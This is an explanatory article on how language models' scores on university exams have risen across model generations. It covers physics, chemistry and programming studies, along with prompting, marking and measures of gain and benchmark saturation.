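# How fast language models have improved on university exams

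## What counts as a model generation, a university exam and a gain

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes whole answers by predicting repeatedly, so anyone can type in an exam question and get an answer that a lecturer can mark. University teachers began testing models this way soon after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the exams have come from physics, engineering, chemistry and programming, and the marks have risen steeply. Yeadon and Halliday (2023), in *Exploring Durham University Physics exams with Large Language Models*, reported an average of 38.6% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 49.4% for its successor GPT-4, on papers with a pass mark of 40%. Two years later, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025), in *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics*, gave OpenAI's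 o3 an exam that 58% of their students in Kaiserslautern, Germany, had failed. The model scored above 90%, better than all 90 students.

Those two results do not add up to a rate of improvement. The exams were different, and so were the instructions to the models.

### Running a model on an exam

A prompt is the text a researcher sends to a model. Most exam studies are zero-shot, which means that the model gets no worked examples and no special training for the exam. A few lines of general instruction usually come before the question. Yeadon and Halliday told the model that it was a physics professor and should show its work step by step, attempt no sketches and stay under 6,000 characters. In *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems* (2025), an earlier study from Kaiserslautern, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues had the model act as a student in a thermodynamics class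 and gave it no feedback along the way.

The wording of a prompt can change a model's score considerably. For *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. GPT-4 scored 55.9% when they asked only the question and 65.1% when they asked it to reason before answering. That nine-point difference is nearly as large as the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 at Durham.

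Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. West (2023), in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, asked ChatGPT to regenerate its answers to the Force Concept Inventory, a 30-item multiple-choice test of Newtonian mechanics. About a third of GPT-3.5's answers varied significantly within ten tries, while GPT-4's hardly changed. In Kaiserslautern the researchers ran every problem three times for this reason. Some studies instead count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, which gives a much higher score and isn't comparable to a student's result, because students can't sit an exam several times and submit their best answer to each question. At EPFL, GPT-4 answered 65.8% of questions correctly by majority vote over eight prompts, but at least one of the eight produced a correct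 answer for 85.1% of questions.

Models also differ in the tools they can use and in whether they can read images. GPT-3.5 could not run calculations, whereas the GPT-4 and GPT-4o that the Kaiserslautern group tested could write and execute Python code. Early models also could not see diagrams. At Durham, the word in a question most strongly associated with a low GPT-4 score was "sketch". West rewrote the figures as text. Other researchers left out every question with an image, and *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) objects that this tests a model only on the part of the exam that suits it. The exam paper that o3 took in 2025 included both diagrams to read and diagrams to draw.

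### The models and their dates

| Released | Model | Developer | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Continued a text; users supplied examples of the task |
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | Followed instructions in a chat |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Much higher exam scores; image input came later |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | Google DeepMind | First of the Gemini line |
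| March 2024 | Claude 3 | Anthropic | Three models of different sizes |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | Text, images and sound in one model |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | First widely used reasoning model; full o1 in December |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Comparable to o1 at lower cost |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | Google DeepMind | Successor to Gemini 2.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | Stronger successor to o1 |
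| May 2025 | Claude 4 | Anthropic | Sonnet and Opus versions |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Automatic choice between quick and slow answering |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Google DeepMind | Included a "Deep Think" version |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | New top line of Claude models |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Last major GPT-5 update before GPT-6 |

OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). Three more releases came within ten days in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced those models on 9 November. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) covered OpenAI's new pair on 17 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranks Neon third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (*Google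 continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). These three are the strongest public models of December 2026. DeepSeek had reached V4 by then.

The biggest qualitative change in the table is the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Earlier models start answering at once, and an early mistake tends to stay in the answer. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate work, where it can check a step, discard it and try another. Developers train it on problems with checkable solutions and reward the attempts that come out right, and sometimes the individual steps as well. The extra writing takes computing time, and on the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, reasoning models have cost 10 to 74 times as much to run as other models.

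Users can often set how much reasoning a model does, so its name alone no longer identifies what a researcher tested. The name GPT-5 is even less specific because it covers a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model and the deployed system have become hard to tell apart.

"Generation" is therefore a loose term. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 as successive generations. On that count, the last step took 29 months and included the releases of GPT-4o, o1 and o3. A study that compares GPT-4o with o1-preview covers four months. One name can also refer to several models. Epoch AI could not find scores for the original GPT-4 on three benchmarks (fixed question sets used to compare models), so it substituted versions from June 2023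 and April 2024. The first Kaiserslautern study lists GPT-4 as a March 2023 release with training data up to April 2023, which cannot be true of a single model. The researchers presumably tested a later update, and the amount of text they say it could handle at once matches GPT-4 Turbo.

### Questions and marking

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark and to get right by luck. With five options, as on the Force Concept Inventory, random guessing gives an average score of 20%. Multiple-choice questions made up 62% of the EPFL collection. The other 38% were open-answer questions, which can include numerical problems, derivations and short explanations.

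In a numerical problem, the student works out a value with a unit. In a derivation, the question often states the final result, and the marks are for the steps that lead to it. Borges and colleagues found GPT-4 consistently weaker in courses with many mathematical derivations than in courses based on code or text. Essay marks depend on a reader's judgement of the argument. Yeadon and Halliday mention that ChatGPT had already earned the highest possible grade on an essay-based physics module while GPT-4 was averaging under 50% on their exam papers.

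The way examiners award marks can affect a score as much as the questions do. In one of the Kaiserslautern problems, water leaves a nozzle at 30 m/s through an opening of 0.2 cm². The mass flow is density times area times speed, 1000 × 0.00002 × 30 = 0.6 kg/s. A student who makes a factor-of-ten error when converting the area gets 6 kg/s. The heat flow in the next part is then wrong too, and so is the pressure before the pump, which is near 5.1 bar instead of 1.2, although every equation is correct. A marker who looks only at final answers would deduct most of the marks, while one who gives partial credit would deduct little beyond those for the conversion error.

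Loubet and colleagues gave half a point for each correct step, partly because marking by final answer would have favoured the two models that could run code. The drawback is that experts disagree on the marks, and the team put the uncertainty of a score at about half a point either way. In the exam that o3 took, the numerical result earned comparatively few marks, and a student could in principle get an A without calculating any numbers.

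Marking by final answer can also go wrong in large question sets where a program checks the answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the checking program gave it zero because the answer key had the equivalent expression (√6/18)P. Physicists then removed 13 faulty questions from a sample of 100 in the same collection, and a better checker re-marked the answers. The model's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% on the remaining 87 questions. Removing the 13 questions could by itself have raised the score to about 30% at most, and the physicists traced most of the apparent errors they reviewed in that collection to the checking program.

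A compromise is to let another language model do the marking. Borges and colleagues had GPT-4 grade open answers on a four-point scale (1, 0.66, 0.33 or 0), and its marks were about 2.75% higher than those of human graders on a sample that both had marked. That difference is tolerable for an average over thousands of questions, but this level of agreement may not carry over to other kinds of exam. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) states its main finding in its title, and its reference includes marks from 22 Durham question setters.

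### Four measures of a gain

The obvious measure of improvement is the percentage-point gain, which is the newer model's score minus the older one's. It counts every point equally, although Epoch AI concedes that going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than going from 50% to 55%.

Two other measures are based on the marks each model lost. The error ratio is the share of marks the older model lost divided by the share the newer model lost. Normalised gain is (new − old)/(100 − old), the fraction of the older model's lost marks that the newer model recovered. The two measures give the same information, because normalised gain equals 1 − 1/(error ratio). Physics teachers use normalised gain to compare a class before and after a course. West applied it to models, treating GPT-3.5 as the student before instruction and GPT-4 as the same student afterwards.

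The fourth measure is the change in log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of marks won to marks lost, so a score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 99% becomes about 4.6. This scale spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, which are close together as percentages.

| Change in score | Point gain | Error ratio | Normalised gain | Log-odds change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
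| 50% to 75% (invented) | 25 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 90% to 95% (invented) | 5 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 50% to 55% (invented) | 5 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 38.6% to 49.4% (Yeadon and Halliday) | 10.8 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 50% to 93.3% (West) | 43.3 | 7.5 | 0.87 | 2.64 |

The gain is 25 points in the first row and 5 in the second, but in both the newer model loses half as many marks as the older one. The first gain is somewhat larger in log-odds because the model's score also rose by half, from 50% to 75%, while a score of 90% can't rise by nearly that much.

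The last two rows both compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, in studies published within a few months of each other. The normalised gain was 0.87 on a conceptual multiple-choice test and 0.18 on full exam papers. The Durham figure is rough because markers received only GPT-4's answers for three of the ten courses. Since a gain describes a pair of models on a particular test, it is risky to quote it without naming the test.

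When a score is near full marks, a single answer can change the error ratio a lot. GPT-4 missed two of West's 30 items, and West notes that one of the two answers would have been right if air resistance counted. Accepting that answer doubles the error ratio from 7.5 to 15 but raises the point gain by only 3.3 percentage points. Percentage gains can also be mistaken for percentage-point gains. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* puts GPT-4 about 17% above GPT-3.5, which is a rise from roughly 20.5 exam points to 24, not a rise of 17 percentage points.

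### Saturation

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models all score close to full marks, so the test can no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires that the top models' scores be statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score the test seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near that maximum, the paper calls this stagnation, because a better kind of model might still score clearly higher.

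The paper's saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A result near 1 means that the leading models are indistinguishable. On an invented test of 400 questions, with a top score of 95% and a fifth-placed score of 93%, the index is about 0.93, in the paper's highest band. The standard error is calculated with the square root of the number of questions, where a textbook would use the number itself, so that huge tests do not dominate. With all 400 questions counted, the same scores give 0.24, which would count as low. The paper's own check shows that this choice barely affects the ranking of tests but moves most of them to a different band. The headline finding that nearly half of 60 benchmarks show saturation is therefore less firm than it sounds.

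In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its index because models had saturated it. Epoch AI found that most tests on which GPT-3 achieved a meaningful score were saturated before GPT-5 came out, so hardly any single test can measure progress from GPT-3 to GPT-5. University exams have the same ceiling, and the difference between models scoring 97% and 98% may be no larger than the difference between two examiners' marks.

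### What each kind of study can show

The cleanest way to measure a gain is to give an older and a newer model the same questions, with the same prompt, tools and markers, so that the difference in marks comes from the models. The weakness of this method is that the questions or answers may be in the newer model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Durham's model solutions were behind a university login, which lowers that risk.

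A newly written exam avoids leaked answers almost entirely. The Kaiserslautern group gave o3 its exam a few days after the students had taken it, and could mark both in the same way. The group could not measure a gain, because no older model took that exam. Its nearest comparison is GPT-4o's 55.2% in late 2024, on easier problems. A score above 90% on the harder exam is plainly a large improvement, but its exact size can't be calculated from these figures.

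Large question sets allow comparisons between subjects. A set covering 50 courses could show that GPT-4 did worse in courses full of derivations than in software engineering, which a single thermodynamics paper could not. But marking that many answers by hand takes a lot of time, so larger collections rely on multiple choice and automatic graders. Durham's staff had time to mark all or part of 42 of their 84 papers. The EPFL set also mixes exam questions with assignments and exercise sheets, all of them text only, so a score of 60% on it is not quite equivalent to 60% in a university exam.

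## The same exam questions given to older and newer models

### Durham's physics exams, 2023

At Durham, the academics who mark the students' exams also marked the models' answers. They marked answers to 593 of roughly 2,410 questions, from 42 papers in ten courses, worth 2,504 marks. The papers dated from 2018 to 2022 and covered all four years of the degree. GPT-4 did considerably worse than the average student in most courses but came close in two. Yeadon and Halliday saw no clear decline in either model's scores from the first year to the fourth.

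The examiners marked three courses, worth 554 of the 2,504 marks, for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5, so the two averages, 38.6% for GPT-3.5 and 49.4% for GPT-4, cover different material. The 10.8-point gap is too wide if GPT-4 did better in those three courses than in the others, and too narrow if it did worse.

Unlike students, both models also had to answer each part of a question without seeing the other parts. A Durham question usually has four to eight lettered parts, and the later ones often refer back ("using your answer to part a)"). Yeadon and Halliday first tried sending each part together with the earlier parts and the model's answers to them, but the messages exceeded OpenAI's length limit, so they sent every part on its own. The examiners recorded a "question error" when a model lacked something it needed. This must have lowered both models' marks. It probably lowered GPT-4's more,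 because GPT-3.5 would have failed many of those parts anyway, so the real gain may have been somewhat larger than 10.8 points.

A technical problem widened the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models had to write their answers in LaTeX, the typesetting language that physicists use for equations. If an answer still would not typeset after three corrections, the examiner received the words "Compilation failed" instead. This happened to 3.04% of GPT-3.5's responses and 0.33% of GPT-4's. If those answers had been of average quality, the gap would have been about one point smaller.

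GPT-3.5 scored zero on 40.1% of the questions and GPT-4 on 30.0%. On the questions where they earned any marks, GPT-3.5 averaged 56.7% and GPT-4 averaged 65.6%. By a rough calculation from these figures, about half of GPT-4's gain came from scoring fewer zeros, and the other half from better answers on the remaining questions.

The gain was also larger on the newer exams. On pre-pandemic exams, the score rose from 41.6% to 50.8%. On those from 2021 and 2022, which Durham had adapted into remote and open-book exams with less factual recall, it rose from 33.6% to 47.5%. Yeadon and Halliday had expected the new style to hurt the models more than it did. GPT-4 scored only 3.3 points lower on the newer exams.

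### School and textbook questions from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2

Yeadon has since re-tested an easier collection of questions with a much newer model. Yeadon and Hardy (2023) had compiled the 1,337 physics questions in *The Impact of AI in Physics Education*: 354 from GCSE papers, which English pupils take at 16, 374 from A-level papers, which they take at 18, and 609 from four introductory university textbooks. More than 99% of the textbook questions were numerical. Yeadon and Hardy marked the school questions using the exam boards' mark schemes. The textbooks had no mark schemes, so they marked answers from three of them right or wrong and gave half marks for near misses on the fourth.

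GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, came close to full marks at all three levels. The scores below are from Yeadon (2026), in *When the Answer Is Free*, and the gains are calculated from those scores.

| Level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.2 | Point gain | Error ratio | Log-odds change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCSE | 81% | 99% | 18 | 19.0 | 3.1 |
| A-level | 63% | 96% | 33 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
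| University textbooks | 23% | 94% | 71 | 12.8 | 4.0 |

The university questions show the largest gain in both points and log-odds. GCSE has the largest error ratio, but that ratio depends on a reported score of 99%, which is rounded. The actual score could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%, which would put the error ratio between about 13 and 38. At the low end, GCSE would have no lead over the university questions. The set has 354 questions, so one percentage point is only three or four questions.

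The 23% is harder to explain. In 2023 the same authors reported 37.4% for GPT-3.5 on the textbook questions with their best prompting method, while their GCSE and A-level figures (83.4% and 63.8%) were close to Yeadon's current ones. The choice of prompt probably doesn't explain the drop, since Yeadon and Hardy found no significant difference between their three methods at university level. Abolishing half marks wouldn't be enough either, because with every question counted equally, it would lower the score by 14 points only if all 175 answers on the two-mark scale had earned exactly one mark. Yeadon may have used a different selection of questions or marked more strictly, but does not explain the change. Starting from 37.4%, the gain at university level is 56.6 points and 3.3 in log-odds, which is still the largest of the three.

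The article is a short piece on teaching and gives few details of its method. It doesn't report who marked GPT-5.2's answers, whether the model could use a calculator, or how questions with figures were handled. Past school papers and popular textbooks are also more likely than Durham's password-protected exams to be in a model's training data.

A better-documented test of a different textbook makes the 94% at least plausible. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, Bralin and Rebello (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025, 1,203 problems from Halliday and Resnick's *Fundamentals of Physics* and ran each one five times. GPT-5 checked the final answers, and the researchers agreed with it on 586 of the 600 they sampled. The model got about 90% right overall, with 96% on text-only problems and 79% on those with images. Yeadon and Hardy rarely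 found a practical way to describe a figure in words, so the text-only score is probably the fairer comparison. If so, o4-mini was already at GPT-5.2's level on such questions in the spring of 2025.

### Ten models at University College London

The most detailed comparison comes from University College London (UCL). For *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues collected answers from ten models between November 2024 and December 2025. They used 30 questions, ten each from classical mechanics, quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, with a mark scheme from earlier UCL research on AI grading (*Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education*, 2024). In each subject, two questions required an explanation and eight a calculation, roughly the mix in an undergraduate exam. One 16-mark mechanics question concerns a go-kart on a circular track.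 The student derives its maximum speed on a flat track, then its speed on a frictionless banked track, and finally a relation between the highest and lowest possible speeds on a banked track with friction.

The researchers used the ordinary web versions of the chatbots and opened a new conversation for every answer. They prompted the model to act as a top physics student and reason step by step. The prompt included the marks available but no worked examples. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers marked the answers by hand. They gave full credit for valid alternative methods and none for a correct final value reached through faulty steps.

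For the first six models, the graders marked one answer to each question in full and scanned the other two for the key steps and results. If they found a mistake in any of the three, they marked all of them in full. For the four later models, they marked every answer in full and then checked it again. Any mistake they missed with the quicker procedure would have raised the older models' scores, so the real gains could be slightly larger than the published ones.

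These are the scores on all 30 questions. The last column combines the three subjects according to their marks.

| Model | Mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism | All 30 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 85.1% | 55.7% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.2% | 87.5% | 74.6% | 82.9% |
| o1 | 90.4% | 95.2% | 77.7% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.8% | 98.2% | 75.8% | 90.5% |
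| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9% | 98.5% | 89.0% | 95.5% |
| o3-mini-high | 99.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% | 96.4% |

The paper calls the last model "ChatGPT-o3", but its list of models gives the full name, o3-mini-high, which is the small o3-mini set to reason at length. It cannot have been the o3 that took the Kaiserslautern thermodynamics exam, because the researchers finished collecting these answers in February 2025 and OpenAI released o3 in April.

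Models were scoring nearly full marks in quantum mechanics by the end of 2024, and in mechanics within weeks after that. Electromagnetism scores started much lower and improved less evenly. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro by about ten points in both quantum mechanics and mechanics, but by only one point in electromagnetism. The researchers attributed the weaker electromagnetism results mostly to trouble with directions in space and a circuit diagram.

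In the second round, in November and December 2025, the team used only 18 of the 30 questions, which it had originally chosen to test the models as markers. This subset leaves out the circuit question, which most of the early models had failed, so the new scores aren't comparable with those in the table above. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.2 both scored 96.6% in electromagnetism on the subset, but comparing V3.2's score with V3's 89.0% on the full set would suggest a gain of 7.6 points.

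Appendix B of the paper lists the older models' scores on the 18 questions, which allows a fair comparison with the newer models. The subset is worth 161 marks, or 483 over three runs. The last two columns are calculated from the subject scores.

| Model | Mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism | All 18 questions | Marks lost (of 483) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 87.0% | 58.5% | 77.0% | 111 |
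| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.5% | 91.0% | 75.5% | 84.5% | 75 |
| o1 | 91.2% | 96.0% | 80.3% | 89.6% | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.3% | 96.6% | 75.5% | 89.4% | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.2% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 97.1% | 14 |
| o3-mini-high | 98.7% | 98.3% | 91.8% | 96.5% | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.2% | 100% | 94.6% | 97.1% | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.7% | 100% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 99.4% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 98.1% | 9 |
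| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 98.1% | 9 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, and the number of marks lost fell from 111 to 5, a factor of about 22. The differences among the newest models are too small to mean much. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model built for speed and low cost, did better in quantum mechanics than Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, but only by three or four marks out of 177. Donaldson and colleagues warn that the questions are too easy to show the full ability of the latest models.

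Newer models' scores also varied less from question to question. In electromagnetism, the standard error on the 18 questions fell from 15.1 points for GPT-4o to 1.3 for GPT-5.1. The paper treats such declines as a sign of growing consistency, but these standard errors don't measure variation between runs. In mechanics, for example, Gemini 3.0 Pro lost one mark out of 159 over three runs, and its published standard error is 0.93 points. That figure comes from comparing its average scores on the six questions, whereas comparing the three runs would give 0.63.

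GPT-5.1's scores must also have varied less from run to run, because it lost only five marks across all its runs. Even if it lost all five in the same run, its best and worst totals were only 3.1 points apart. GPT-4o's scores could vary much more, and the team chose its answers for the grading tests because their quality varied the most.

A third set of 15 new questions, all requiring a diagram, left more room for improvement. Across the three subjects, weighted by marks, GPT-4o scored 83%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 89%, GPT-5.1 95% and Gemini 3.0 Pro 99%. The researchers ran all the models in late 2025, and they suspect that OpenAI had improved GPT-4o's handling of images since their first round. If that is right, the gain from the original 2024 GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 would be larger than the 12 points measured here.

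### Chemistry from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5

*Exploring the Potential of Using ChatGPT in Chemistry Education* (Morbidoni, Mascitti and colleagues, 2026) tested the longest series of models in any of these studies: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5, the last at several levels of reasoning effort. The university set had 75 multiple-choice questions, 10 open questions and 100 exercises in stoichiometry, the calculation of how much of each substance a reaction consumes and produces. A school-level set had another 150 multiple-choice and 10 open questions.

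Accuracy and consistency improved with successive models, and the two reasoning models, o1-preview and GPT-5, did best. The earlier models generally got the concepts right but often made arithmetic mistakes, especially in chemical equilibrium problems and in balancing redox reactions, where electrons pass from one substance to another. GPT-5 made far fewer of these mistakes. Questions that called for judgement or historical context continued to cause errors. The choice of model affected results more than the wording of the prompt, though wording did matter for some tasks, such as redox balancing.

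In *Have to Shake It Up*, Kortemeyer (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 46.9 out of 60 on a general chemistry exam at ETH Zurich, about as well as the best students. A year later GPT-5-Thinking, the slower reasoning version of GPT-5, scored 55 on the same exam and beat every student in the course. The chemist who had supplied the exam graded both attempts. The score rose from 78.2% to 91.7%, a gain of 13.5 percentage points, and GPT-4o lost 2.6 times as many marks as the newer model. GPT-5-Thinking also had less help, since its only instruction was to solve the attached exam.

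GPT-4o incorrectly answered a question about mixing three moles of water at 100 °C with one mole of ice at 0 °C. The hot water has to melt the ice and then warm the melted ice to the final temperature T. Warming a mole of water by one degree takes 75.3 joules and melting a mole of ice takes 6,010 joules, so 3 × 75.3 × (100 − T) = 6,010 + 75.3 × T, which gives 55 °C. GPT-4o's answer was 73.6 °C. Kortemeyer suspects that it left out the heat needed to warm the melted ice, which would give nearly the same value. In another question, it correctly predicted that a solution would be slightly basic, then calculated an acidic pH of 5.5 and did not address the contradiction. According to Kortemeyer, GPT-5-Thinking still had trouble only with the problems that had graphics.

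### Concept tests and questions on which newer models did worse

The steepest early gain was on the Force Concept Inventory, a test with hardly any calculation, where GPT-3.5 got 15 of 30 items right and GPT-4 got 28. Those scores come from the second version of West's experiment. The first version, reported in *AI and the FCI* (West, 2023), used only the 23 items that a text-only model could reasonably attempt. GPT-3.5 got 15 of those right and GPT-4 got 22. West later added the other seven items, which needed heavier rewriting to replace their figures. GPT-3.5's total stayed at 15, so it got all seven wrong unless some of its other answers changed. GPT-4 got six of them right. Adding those items raised the measured gain from 30 percentage points to 43, although the models were the same.

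West also gave the test to 415 students at the end of a university mechanics course in 2018. On the full 30 items, GPT-3.5 would have been in the 39th percentile of that class and GPT-4 above the 96th. West rated the models' explanations on the 23 items too, and judged 10 of GPT-3.5's and 20 of GPT-4's to be entirely correct by the standard of an expert physicist.

In *AI is ready, but are the students?*, Stone, Zhang and Utter (2026) used GPT-5 to repeat an experiment that another team had run with GPT-4. Both models took the *Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics*, a set of 26 questions in which students read an object's motion from a graph. The researchers gave GPT-5 each question 60 times, always in a new conversation with its memory switched off. GPT-5 averaged 84% accuracy, compared with 43% for GPT-4.

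The changes behind that average were very uneven. GPT-5 answered 15 of the 26 questions correctly every time, including one that GPT-4 had answered correctly in only 1.6% of attempts. Its accuracy on the other 11 averaged about 62%. On one of those, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs among the answer options. With 60 attempts per question, a drop of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

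Newer models can score lower on whole tests too. *MaterialFigBENCH* (2026) gave the chatbot versions of OpenAI's models one attempt at each of 137 college materials-science problems, all with figures. GPT-4o solved 32.8%, o1 43.8% and o3-mini-high 33.6%, so the newer of the two reasoning models did clearly worse. At UCL, the newer one had done better. GPT-5 in its standard mode solved 40.9%, only four problems fewer than o1, a difference that could easily be luck. GPT-5-Thinking solved 55.5%.

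In the same study, GPT-4o and o1 scored seven or eight points lower through OpenAI's programming interface than in the chatbot, even though the interface runs were later. That difference is more than half the gap between GPT-4o and o1. Comparing an old score from one with a new score from the other could therefore misstate the improvement by several points.

### Where the largest jump fell

A test of only two models can't show when the improvement between them happened. Yeadon's re-test, for example, compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-5.2. Bralin and Rebello's results suggest that most of the improvement on textbook questions had happened by April 2025, but their questions came from a different book. The UCL figures are more useful because they cover several models from each company, all tested on the same 18 questions.

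| Step | Point gain | Error ratio | Log-odds change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 12.6 | 2.2 | 0.95 |
| o1 to o3-mini-high | 6.8 | 2.9 | 1.15 |
| o3-mini-high to GPT-5.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2.0 Flash | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash | 7.7 | 3.6 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.0 Pro | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V3.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.45 |

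Whether OpenAI's gains shrank over time depends on the measure. In percentage points, the largest jump came with o1, and each later step was at most about half the size of the one before. The steps grew slightly when measured by error ratio or log-odds. I would not read much into that growth, because GPT-5.1 lost only five marks. Losing three more over the three runs would have made its step the smallest of OpenAI's three on both measures, rather than the largest.

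Google's models improved most between Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash on every measure, and electromagnetism accounted for 28 of the 37 marks gained. In both companies' series, the biggest rise in points coincides with the move to a reasoning model. The chemistry results fit this pattern, since o1-preview and GPT-5 did best and Morbidoni and colleagues attribute that to the models' reasoning.

DeepSeek-V3 is the exception. It isn't a reasoning model, but it lost only 14 marks while o1 lost 50, so V3's successor had almost no room to improve. The prompt told every model to work step by step, which may have given V3 some of the benefit of a reasoning model on problems of this length.

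## Whole courses and degree programmes tested again

A course grade usually depends on homework, tests, lab work and projects as well as the exam, and some courses require a minimum mark in every part. A model that would do well in the exam can still fail the course, sometimes by a few marks. Several groups of teachers have tested models on most of the graded work in a course, and a few have repeated the test with a newer model.

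### Python courses with a minimum mark for every part

Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues collected 599 exercises (530 multiple-choice questions and 69 coding tasks) from three Python courses for *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?* (2023). OpenAI's models at the time failed all three courses. GPT-4 came out soon afterwards, and Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues gave it the same exercises in *Thrilled by Your Progress!* (2023).

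The oldest model in the comparison is text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The newest model before GPT-4 is text-davinci-003, which the researchers call GPT-3.5. They didn't give text-davinci-001 the coding tasks because it couldn't write usable solutions.

| Assessment | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
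| Beginners' course, tests | 29.9% | 51.4% | 56.1% | 85.0% |
| Intermediate course, tests | 31.1% | 63.2% | 67.9% | 89.6% |
| Project course, tests | 30.9% | 48.1% | 65.4% | 79.0% |
| Project course, coding, first attempt | not tested | not reported | 53.6% | 71.7% |
| Project course, coding, after feedback | not tested | not reported | 66.4% | 83.4% |

The beginners' and intermediate courses have five tests each, and a student must score at least 70% on every one. Of those ten tests, text-davinci-001 passed none, text-davinci-002 one, text-davinci-003 four and GPT-4 all ten. The number of passes did not closely follow the average score. Text-davinci-002 averaged 27 points more than text-davinci-001 over both courses but passed only one more test. Text-davinci-003 gained less than five further points and passed three more tests. It got 12 out of 17 on object-oriented programming, where 11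 would have been a fail.

To pass the project course, students need 70% in each of eight units and 75% overall. Projects count for 80% of a unit and tests for 20%. Five points per project are for a written reflection, which the researchers assumed a model could earn. Under these rules, text-davinci-003 passed four units and finished with 67.3%.

When they tested GPT-4, Savelka and colleagues did not apply this rule. They concluded that its coding score would almost certainly be enough to pass, provided the course set no minimum for individual projects. But their earlier paper gives a minimum for each unit. Applying that rule to GPT-4's published scores gives an overall mark of about 83%, well above the required 75%, but only six passes out of eight units. GPT-4 would have got about 58% in software development and 67% in data analysis, and so would have failed the course. (The same calculation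 for text-davinci-003 reproduces the published 67.3%.)

GPT-4 would have passed data analysis with one more correct answer on a five-question test. In software development, 24 of the 95 coding points were for tasks that the researchers never attempted, because they involved moving files or using the command line. If GPT-4 had earned those points, its mark for the unit would have been about 77%.

The coding scores also depended on how many attempts a model got. An automatic grader gave a hint after each submission, and the model tried again until it had full marks or submitted the same code twice. GPT-4 recovered 41% of the points it had lost on its first attempts, while text-davinci-003 recovered 28%. Some of the remaining faults were easy for a person to fix. For example, GPT-4 could shorten its lines of code to under 100 characters, but when a stricter style checker set the limit at 79,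 it failed to split the text in an 81-character line.

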